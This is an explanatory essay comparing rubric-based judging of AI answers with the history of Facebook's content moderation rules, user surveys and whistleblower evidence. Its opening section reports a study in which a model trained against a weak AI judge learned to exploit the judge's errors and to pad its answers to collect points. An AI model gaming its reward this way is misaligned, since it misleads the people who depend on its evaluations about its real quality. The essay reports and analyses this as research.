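Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing other warning signs, and −2 for a false medical claim, with the last criterion scored by adding 2 points if the answer avoids such a claim. An answer that gives both pieces of advice but makes a false claim earns (5 + 3 + 0)/10, or 0.8. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance, and says nothing false, earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Training would favour the first answer, though a doctor who read both might well prefer the second.

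### A model that improved on its rubric and got worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this formula to train a small open model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own machine-written rubric, which an AI judge applied during training. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results.

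When the training judge was weak, the model learned to exploit its mistakes. For example, the judge often gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement. Early in the medical training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

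The better judge didn't solve the second problem, which came from the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three strong models pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the same model after training with the better judge. The strong models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models compared the same answers both times, so the reversal came from the rubrics.

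The judges without rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers classified 90.2% of the criteria, by weight, as rewarding an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" points that the model earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" points fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

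All the judges in this comparison were AI models, so it doesn't show that people would have preferred the original answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found reasonable agreement between their three strong models and medical and scientific experts, but the comparison tested only whether an answer met a given criterion, not which of two answers was better overall. The judges "without rubrics" also had written instructions to score five named qualities and pay special attention to false claims. The study therefore compares long, specific lists with a short, general one, and no judge in it relied on anything like a rater's unexplained unease.

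The evidence that the imbalance in weights caused the decline is also indirect, since the researchers didn't retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties, though one comparison suggests that it did. On questions from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, 22.5% of the weight concerned things to avoid. Among the prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the rubric favoured the trained model while the general instructions favoured the original on 33%, compared with 70% for the machine-written rubrics.

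*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on training a model to write short stories using written criteria, with people judging some of the results. With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving according to a separate AI judge. The researchers then introduced the criteria one at a time and had the training judge compare stories in pairs. Human judges preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training on written criteria can therefore produce improvements that people notice, at least in fiction.

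### Why faults are harder to list than merits

Someone writing a rubric for the chest pain question can probably name most of what a good answer should contain, but a bad answer could invent a drug, bury the urgent advice under ten paragraphs, sound too sure of a diagnosis, or go wrong in a way nobody has seen before. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is why rubrics contain so few penalties.

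A broad criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", covers many faults, but the judge still has to recognize them. The same is true of an instruction to mark down "manipulative" answers.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite point about safety in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They argue that unsafe text is easier to describe than safe text, because nobody would define a safe answer as one that contains restaurant recommendations or travel advice. Both observations can be right. Weapons, drugs and slurs are dangers that already have names, so a guideline writer can list them. Praise that might feed a teenage girl's eating disorder is much harder to anticipate, and would seem to be a merit under most lists of criteria.

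### What better criteria recover

Mahmoud's study used machine-generated rubrics. Human experts may write better ones, and *RubricBench* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gathered 1,147 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences, favouring pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, usually four to six. They didn't see the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one.

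AI judges tried to pick the preferred answer under three conditions:

| AI judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time, and some judges did worse because the pairs were chosen to be misleading. With experts' criteria, every judge matched people's choices far more often. In this case, splitting the judgment brought the verdict closer to people's, at least for AI judges. This is also a reason to be cautious about Mahmoud's result, because AI judges without detailed criteria can choose answers that people reject.

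In one example, a user asked, roughly, what 120,000 would grow to over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The machine-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3%. The experts had identified this implied requirement before seeing anyone miss it. Many of the losses blamed on the use of written criteria may therefore come from bad criteria.

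Even the best combination in these tests left about 15% of human choices unexplained. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remainder to ambiguous preferences and to judges that misapply good criteria. One judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its explanation. Such errors don't show whether the criteria were incomplete.

*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Tencent's AI search engine Yuanbao, found a smaller gain on a different task. People chose which of two sets of web pages would better support an answer to a query, and an AI judge made the same choice for 2,000 such pairs. The judge agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one, so the rubric removed about a third of the disagreement. Language models wrote most of the criteria, but they based them on the pages the search engine had found.

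Removing the criteria about faults lowered agreement with human verdicts by 6.5 percentage points, more than removing any other part of the method. Giving all the criteria equal weight lowered it by only 0.3 points. This comparison with human verdicts supports Mahmoud's emphasis on penalties.

Lu and colleagues also sorted the remaining 21% into genuine misses (7 points), queries so unclear that neither set was better (4 points), and cases in which a set only partly met the criteria (10 points). The unclear queries probably contributed mostly noise, since people had little basis for choosing. In the genuine misses, people may have seen something that the criteria lacked. The partly satisfied cases could reflect either noise or missing information, because people might weigh an incomplete set differently from the rubric with or without a good reason. But people in this study were judging whether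 pages were useful, current and authoritative, so any missing information needn't have been moral.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

A company can also derive criteria from choices that people have already made, instead of asking experts to write them. In 2024 Arduin Findeis and colleagues called this Inverse Constitutional AI, because it reverses Anthropic's method of giving a model written principles to judge by. A language model reads pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, and proposes principles that could explain the preferences. The procedure merges similar principles, tests how well each predicts the choices, and keeps a short list. An AI judge then tries to reproduce the original choices using only that list.

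The wrongly predicted choices give a direct measure of what the list leaves out. The short lists left a substantial share of real human preferences unexplained. Some of that share is unexplained because the method aims for a handful of principles, which can't describe every consideration. Some must come from careless choices, and some from disagreements between raters that no single list can capture. Different lists may also fit the same choices about equally well, so a list's good fit doesn't prove that raters were following its principles.

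*Support Vector Rubrics*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), takes the same idea much further. Their system built a bank of 1,024 criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers with recorded preferences. It kept returning to the pairs it still got wrong, or got right only narrowly, and asked a language model for criteria that would separate them. To compare two new answers, it selects a few relevant criteria and calculates

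$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is positive if the first answer does better on criterion $i$ and negative if the second does, $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i$ is its relevance to the request. The system picks the first answer if $F$ is above zero.

On RubricBench, this method matched 82.8% of human choices, compared with 83.1% for the experts' criteria and 59.0% for criteria that the same AI judge wrote for itself. The system produced its criteria from people's choices alone, without ever seeing the experts' criteria. This is good evidence that written criteria can recover much of a preference that people haven't explained.

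The learned criteria were weak on safety, scoring 83.8% on that part of RubricBench compared with 92.5% for the experts' criteria. On two other collections of safety comparisons, the learned criteria lowered the judge's accuracy from 91.4% with no criteria to 82.8%, and from 83.3% to 72.4%. Sun and colleagues point out that only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concerned safety, because few of the training pairs did. Criteria that describe most choices well can therefore still misjudge rare, serious ones that an overall judgment would have got right, although the overall judgment here was an AI model's.

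### Inferring a rater's unstated policy

These methods look for criteria that fit many people's choices at once. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to describe how each rater decides. They infer a rater's reasons from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models. They don't ask raters for their reasons because that would take time and because psychologists have found that people often misreport how they reached a decision.

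The method begins with a list of features that a text might contain, such as a mention of a weapon. Software marks which features appear in each text and fits a simple rule to each rater's labels. One rule might be that a text is unsafe if it mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it contains a slur. Because every rater's rule uses the same list, researchers can compare the rules and see where two raters differ.

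They applied this to 123 people who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, the collection rated by a diverse group. Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject after a harmful remark without refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Safety experts had labelled the examples of all three patterns as safe.

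The first group had misunderstood the task. The other two had noticed something that a guideline writer might want to address, and the researchers could identify it without asking anyone to explain. If a rater keeps flagging answers and can't say why, a fitted rule may also suggest a reason, which the company can test by editing the answers. Oesterling and colleagues ran such a test with AI raters, who often changed their verdicts from unsafe to safe when the features that a rule depended on were removed.

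The rules reproduced about 90% of the reference labels in one safety dataset and 76% in another, leaving about 10% and 24% unexplained. They reproduced between 71% and 83% of five AI raters' labels on the first dataset. These figures don't measure how well the rules describe the individual people in DICES, who may be less consistent.

Some of the remainder is probably carelessness, but some must come from the design. A language model helped draw up the list of features, and a rule can't include a danger missing from that list. The features can also only count against a text. If a rater lets a mention of drugs pass because the speaker is plainly trying to quit, the rule can't directly represent this. It would miss the kind of leniency that Balagopalan and colleagues may have found, and that leniency would look just like random error.

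### What the unexplained choices contain

Even perfect criteria can't fully predict choices that people make inconsistently. In the hate speech experiment where raters labeled the same texts twice, a rater departed from her usual label about 15% of the time. Someone who knew every rater's usual label for each text could therefore predict only about 85% of the labels. If people were equally inconsistent about the pairs in RubricBench, noise alone could account for the 15% that the experts' criteria left unexplained, but we can't tell from the accuracy figure whether it does.

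Sun's learned criteria and the experts' criteria each got about 17% of the RubricBench pairs wrong, but only 42 pairs (3.7%) were wrong under both. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 33 shared errors. Each set was right on most of the pairs that the other got wrong, so one list could explain many of the choices that the other couldn't.

But a low number of shared failures can understate how often both judges lack a relevant criterion, because a judge without one still has an even chance of picking the right answer. If both judges were in effect guessing independently, they would both be wrong on a quarter of those pairs. The 42 shared failures could therefore come from as many as 168 such pairs, about 15% of the collection.

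Sun and colleagues examined the 42 pairs. They attributed 19 to the AI judge's limits, such as failing to check whether an answer began with a verb, and 5 to probable mistakes in the recorded preferences. They classified the other 18 as matters of taste, with no verifiable criterion. Those 18 are the most interesting to anyone defending raters' intuitions, but "taste" covers both passing whims and real qualities that nobody managed to name.

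Asking the same people to choose again would help identify whims, but it wouldn't help distinguish real dangers from lasting prejudices. Making the criteria match people's choices more closely wouldn't do so either, since criteria that matched perfectly would also reproduce any prejudice behind those choices.

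## What happened when content moderation replaced gut feeling with rules

Charlotte Willner, who joined Facebook in 2007, recalls in The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself* that the first moderators' guidelines filled about a page. People at the office often summed them up as "If something makes you feel bad in your gut, take it down." Within a few years, Facebook had replaced that instruction with thousands of words of rules. It also surveyed users about what upset them, so its history offers some evidence of what the rules missed and whether moderators' gut feelings would have caught it.

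### From one page to a rulebook

Willner's husband, Dave, arrived in 2008 as one of twelve full-time moderators. The guidance was a list of things to delete, such as nudity and praise of Hitler, with no reasons given. *Men Are Scum* (Van Zuylen-Wood, 2019), a magazine report from inside Facebook's policy team, describes him clicking through 15,000 photos a day and removing whatever made him uncomfortable. Over an eight-hour day that is less than two seconds per photo, hardly enough time to work out why a photo made him uncomfortable.

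Moderating by gut feeling probably worked as well as it did because Facebook's early moderators resembled its users. Most moderators worked in Palo Alto and were fresh from college, and most users were American students, so a photo that bothered one group would often bother the other. The resemblance weakened as Facebook grew from about 145 million monthly users in 2008 to 1.2 billion in 2013. In 2009 it opened an office in Dublin and started to outsource moderation, and it later added a team in Hyderabad.

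Dave Willner wanted every Facebook moderator to reach the same verdict on a post. He thought that forty moderators told to delete racist posts would never agree on which posts were racist, so he tried to write rules about things anyone could see. He said a company could ask people to delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes. His first draft, in 2009, ran to about 15,000 words. For threats of violence, Facebook's policy staff settled on four details, which were a time, a place, a method and a target. Moderators removed any threat that gave three of them. Under that rule, a man's threat that named only his wife as the target would stay up, although she might know that he meant it.

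Appeals seem to have played little part in the change. According to Van Zuylen-Wood, Facebook first let users appeal the removal of individual posts in 2018, the same year it published its full rules. The main fairness argument for written rules is that people can contest decisions, but users could not begin to do so until nearly a decade after Facebook wrote the rules.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the early moderators were right, so we can't tell whether the rules reduced mistakes overall. Gut feeling certainly led to some bad mistakes. In 2007 YouTube, which also relied on loose guidance then, took down a video of four men beating a prisoner in a cell. An Egyptian activist had posted it to expose police brutality, and YouTube restored it after journalists and protesters explained this. The video had no title, and a moderator's horror at the beating, however reasonable, was no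 help in working out why it had been posted.

Detailed rules led to the same kind of mistake. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Facebook's moderators removed news photographs of people with severed limbs because the images plainly broke the rule on graphic violence. The company later restored them. A month afterwards, it defended leaving up jokes about violent rape, which its rules allowed, until advertisers began to withdraw. In *Custodians of the Internet*, Tarleton Gillespie recounts how moderators deleted the famous photograph of Kim Phuc, a naked girl burned by napalm in Vietnam, and suspended the Norwegian journalist who had posted it in 2016. Most people would have seen at once that the photograph was neither pornography nor cruelty.

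### "Men are scum"

In autumn 2017, women were publicly describing sexual harassment in what became the #MeToo movement. The comedian Marcia Belsky wrote "Men are scum" under a Facebook post by a friend who had been sharing abusive comments she had received from men. Facebook banned Belsky for 30 days. Dozens of women then posted the same sentence in protest, and moderators deleted those posts too.

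The moderators were applying the rules correctly. Facebook defined hate speech as an attack on people for a protected characteristic, including gender, race and religion. The company treated dehumanizing words as one of the worst forms of attack, and a revision finished in October 2017 put "scum" in the same tier as calls to kill.

Facebook's policy staff knew that many people found the result absurd. They also had internal research showing that attacks on women upset users more than attacks on men. One option was to punish all attacks on gender less severely, but "women are scum" would then stay up as well. Another was to give women more protection than men. Monika Bickert, who led the team, disliked having a policy that covered everybody except men. Four working groups spent about four months on 6,800 examples of gendered hate speech. One staff member said that it was easy to defend "men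 are disgusting", but that it felt wrong to allow the same remark about gay men or Chinese men. In January 2019 the team decided to leave the policy unchanged.

This resembled reflective equilibrium, in which people test a rule against their judgments about other cases. Almost everyone on the team favoured taking differences in power into account in principle, and they could explain why. They gave up the idea because they couldn't find a version that thousands of moderators could apply to more than two billion users.

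The intuition that the rule overrode was also lenient. People felt that a post was harmless, whereas the argument about lost warnings concerns posts that seem harmful. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found that verdicts built from ticked features erred toward harshness when compared with direct judgments of whether someone had broken a rule. So a company that studies only its raters' unease would miss some of the errors that rigid criteria cause.

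The academic study *Men Are Scum* (Nurik, 2019) draws on interviews with women from the protest whom Facebook had censored, and describes moderation as often unclear, subjective and discriminatory. The interviewees came from a movement against the policy, so the interviews can't show how users in general saw it. Facebook eventually moved some way towards the protesters' position. In December 2020 the Washington Post reported that the company's software would stop automatically deleting many contemptuous remarks about men, white people and Americans, though the written policy still prohibited them.

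### How much moderators can still decide

Interviews with moderators suggest that they still have opinions about the rules but can seldom act on them. For her 2019 book *Behind the Screen*, Sarah Roberts interviewed moderators who worked for large American platforms. One, whom she calls Max Breen, met his company's policy staff every week and repeatedly argued that blackface should count as hate speech. They listened but didn't change the rule. In 2020 Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen reported similar frustration among moderators in Finland, who wanted to use their judgment to improve discussions and felt that the job made them work like machines.

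Audits enforce this. In 2019 Casey Newton of The Verge described a Facebook contractor in Phoenix where a second employee re-examined 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions every week. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, and a moderator who removed the right post but gave the wrong reason still lost marks. Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019), a commentary on Newton's article, accepts that such nitpicking is dehumanizing but argues that the pressure comes from journalists, who would also blame Facebook if a moderator deleted a picture of a mother breastfeeding because the rulebook had no exception for it.

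Like the usual checks on raters' labels, these audits measure only whether moderators follow the rules, so they count it as an error when a moderator deletes a harmful post that breaks no rule. Even with the audits, moderators' decisions were far from perfectly consistent. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases.

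Senior staff at Facebook still used discretion. In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a call for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the United States. Facebook's rules required moderators to remove calls for exclusion, but the company left the post up. The New Yorker reports that moderators in Dublin, including some who covered the Middle East, complained to their supervisors. A former employee had the impression that senior staff wanted to calm down some emotional Muslims, although many of those who objected weren't Muslim and their message was "In our expert opinion, this post violates the policies."

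By 2017 the internal guidance explicitly allowed calls to keep a group out of a country, and one of its examples repeated Trump's words. Facebook says that it has never weakened its protections against hate speech and that it sometimes makes exceptions for newsworthy statements by public figures. But if the former employee is right, managers mistook a reasoned objection for a feeling. Any scheme that invites raters to report unease runs this risk, because a manager may find it convenient to record a clear complaint as unease.

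### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

A company with content rules can count the posts that break them, but Facebook had to ask users to learn what else was wrong with the site. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported for the New York Times that Facebook engineers and data scientists shared the results of a project called "P(Bad for the World)" with colleagues in November 2020. The company had asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached a lot of people.

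The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts lower in people's feeds. The model resembles the preference model in RLHF, which also learns from judgments that people don't have to justify. In early tests, users saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for that decrease. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

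A company spokesman replied that Facebook never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no power over such decisions. The fall in visits is still plausible, because outside researchers have found a similar effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own writing became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, and that what holds their attention isn't necessarily good for them.

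Matt Katsaros, who studied hate speech for Facebook, told Van Zuylen-Wood that too much ugliness drives people away. Both findings may be true if a little hostility attracts users and a lot repels them. Either way, the "bad for the world" experiment shows a conflict between what people said about posts and what they did. Their clicks and visits alone would have given Facebook no reason to demote the posts.

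It is less clear that the survey found harm, because a user might call a post bad for the world for spreading a lie, reporting an earthquake, or praising a politician she can't stand. The Times doesn't say how many of these posts broke Facebook's rules, or whether they harmed people who saw them. It would help to check whether users with opposite politics picked the same posts. psychoftech's *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports on independent surveys of American adults and examines how people describe such content and what effects they think it has. Their answers would at least help distinguish posts that spread lies from posts that report bad news.

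Facebook also built a model that relied less on opinion. It looked for "hate bait", posts that break no hate speech rule but provoke many hateful comments. Researchers can count those comments without asking anyone how a post made them feel. Facebook used the model only in groups, not on public pages. People with knowledge of the discussions told the Times that the policy team feared it would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, denied that politics was the reason. He argued that the model could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that opponents could hurt a page by filling it with abuse.

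### Complaints that broke no rule

The best-known evidence about what Facebook's rules missed comes from Arturo Bejar, an engineer. He was responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. Bejar (2023) gave a US Senate subcommittee several figures in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*. They come from different sites and periods and measure different things.

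| Finding | Where and when |
|---|---|
| Well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no policy | Facebook, before 2015 |
| In 50% of the issues teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to staff | Facebook, before 2015 |
| 51% of users surveyed had a bad or harmful experience in the past week | Instagram, by 2021 |
| 13% of users aged 13 to 15 received unwanted sexual advances in the past week | Instagram, by 2021 |

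Bejar also wrote to Zuckerberg in October 2021 that only 1% of the people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in 2% of the reported cases. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have a bad experience in a given week, 51 would report it, and one would get the content removed.

We can't tell from the first figure in the table how many of those 5,100 experiences involved content that broke a rule. Bejar said in the same email that nobody at the company knew. He suspected that enforcing policy might address only a single-digit percentage of what was harming people, but he put this to Zuckerberg as a question.

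In his example, his 16-year-old daughter posted a video about cars, and someone commented that she should get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her deeply but broke no rule. Nearly three years earlier, Facebook had confirmed that it would keep deleting the statement "men are scum". Anyone comparing the two remarks without a rulebook would probably have thought the one aimed at a particular girl was worse.

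In the email, Bejar wrote that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances. He explains in his notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection he gave to the Senate, that this was a share of those who had already reported some bad experience. The share of all users that age was 13%. Survey figures also depend on how the question is worded. psychoftech's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* found that just over one in four American adults reported something on any platform that had affected them negatively, about half of Instagram's figure for a single app. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so neither refutes the other.

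In a 2018 study described in the documents, Facebook's researchers asked users to rate content that broke its policies and borderline content that came close to breaking them. According to Bejar's notes, users rated the two as equally harmful. If so, the line that moderators enforced did not correspond to any difference that users felt. Users might still have been wrong about which posts did lasting damage, since the study collected their ratings but did not follow up with them.

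Meta (Facebook until 2021) prefers to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Bejar objects that this leaves out most of what distresses people. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied in 2023 that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure two different things and that the company acts on both. He is right that they differ, but prevalence doesn't count distressing content that the rules allow.

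### The court cases of 2026

Béjar repeated his account under oath in August 2026, when a group of American states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he described several internal studies that asked users, including teenagers, about harmful content and the negative feelings that went with it. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* says his evidence showed that young users had harmful experiences much more often than Meta publicly admitted.

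Meta's lawyers denied that the company had deceived anyone and said it had tried to address the risks to teenagers. In cross-examination, one of them asked Bejar whether he had solved any of the problems he worked on, and he answered that none had been solved. His answer supports Meta's point that the problems are difficult, but it has no bearing on whether the surveys were accurate.

Meta agreed to settle with 47 states for $17 billion in the trial's second week, before a jury ruled (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In March, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health (PBS News, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). Bejar testified there too, but WTOP notes that the state built its case on an undercover investigation in which agents posed as children and recorded the sexual approaches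 they received. The verdict therefore lends only indirect support to what users told Meta in surveys.

The settlement may produce better evidence. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and will publish summaries of the findings. CyberInsider adds that Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. A quick response is less useful if it only tells a teenager that the post breaks no rule. CyberInsider also reports that Meta must give a new research foundation data from users who consent, which researchers could use to find out whether teenagers who report distress over permitted posts are worse off months later.

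### Users' distress and reviewers' unease

Bejar's figures all concern users' reactions. They are not evidence for moderators' intuitions, because in half of the cases teenagers found most intense, his team looked at the content and saw nothing wrong with it.

Suppose a girl reports a photo of four smiling classmates because they took it at a party they had deliberately not invited her to. The rules allow the photo, and a moderator going by gut feeling would allow it too. The girl's distress depends on facts about her life that aren't in the picture. Removing the rules wouldn't help her, and deleting the photo might not help much either.

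Reviewers' intuitions might help more with the other half of the cases. If both of the early Facebook figures applied to the same 100 reports, 50 would look benign and fewer than 10 would break a policy. At least 40 would then break no policy without looking benign, and a moderator's unease might be useful there. This estimate is rough because the 90% figure covers reports from all users, and teenagers' worst experiences may have broken the rules more often. Bejar also doesn't say how many cases his team examined or how they decided what was benign. His team knew that someone had complained about each post, whereas a moderator relying on her own unease has to pick out such posts from thousands of others.

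When a comment humiliates a user, her distress is part of the harm, while a moderator's discomfort is at most evidence of it. Bejar told Zuckerberg that a person who experiences racism or harassment is "the source of truth for that". This is persuasive about how she feels, but less so about whether the other person did anything wrong. His team found that 90% of people whose posts someone had reported said they hadn't meant to upset anyone. Some were no doubt making excuses, but the classmates at the party may not have thought about it.

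Facebook once based a rule for bullying reports on the feelings of the person reporting. Moderators couldn't see the history between the two people, so the company decided to take a post down if a private individual said it was about them and they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who was in charge of policy at the time, was certain that people abused this rule to get rid of posts they had no right to remove, but he never found out whether it was the right decision.

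Bejar's team tried an approach that didn't depend on removing content. When a teenager reported a problem, the site asked what was happening, what emotion it caused and how strong that emotion was, then offered help based on the answers. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions. After the team tested and rewrote them with teenagers, 82% did, even though there were more steps. The increase shows that young people will describe a bad experience if the form gives them words for it, but it doesn't show that the help worked. The tools were gone by the time Bejar came back in 2019.

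People who rate chatbot answers know as little about the user as moderators do, so a developer looking for harm that depends on a user's circumstances would have to ask the users.

### What the work does to moderators' reactions

Moderators also see far more disturbing material than most people, which could change how informative their reactions are. A former employee in Dublin told The New Yorker that Trump's post about Muslims was probably not the most shocking thing he saw that day, since the job involved watching beheadings. Thousands of moderators joined a lawsuit claiming the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. Facebook settled it for $52 million in 2020. The company says it provides counsellors and a telephone helpline.

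Moderators whose health suffers may or may not judge posts less well, and the closest evidence on hate speech comes from people outside the job. In a 2018 experiment with 76 people in Poland, Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski exposed some participants to a series of hateful comments. Afterwards, those participants were less sensitive to hate speech than a control group and more prejudiced against the people it targeted. A moderator reads more hate speech in a week than they did in the whole experiment, but she also has training and a reason to read critically, so the effect on her could be weaker or stronger.

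In 2024 Hause Lin and colleagues reported a field experiment with about 200 employees of a moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. People tend to find a statement more believable once they have seen it before, and the moderators likewise gave more credence to false claims they had already seen in their work. Prompting them to think about accuracy protected them from this effect. In Newton's Phoenix interviews, several moderators also said that colleagues had come to believe conspiracy theories from the videos they reviewed. Moderators' sense that a claim is suspicious may therefore fade as the claim becomes familiar.

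Exposure could also have the opposite effect. Post-traumatic stress often makes people more alert to threats, so a traumatized moderator might see danger in harmless posts. No published study appears to have followed moderators' reactions from their first week onwards. A company could run one by showing new recruits a set of old posts, some that had badly upset users and some that hadn't, and showing the same set to those still in the job six months later. Weaker reactions to both kinds would mean the work had dulled the moderators, while weaker reactions to only the harmless posts would mean they had become better judges.
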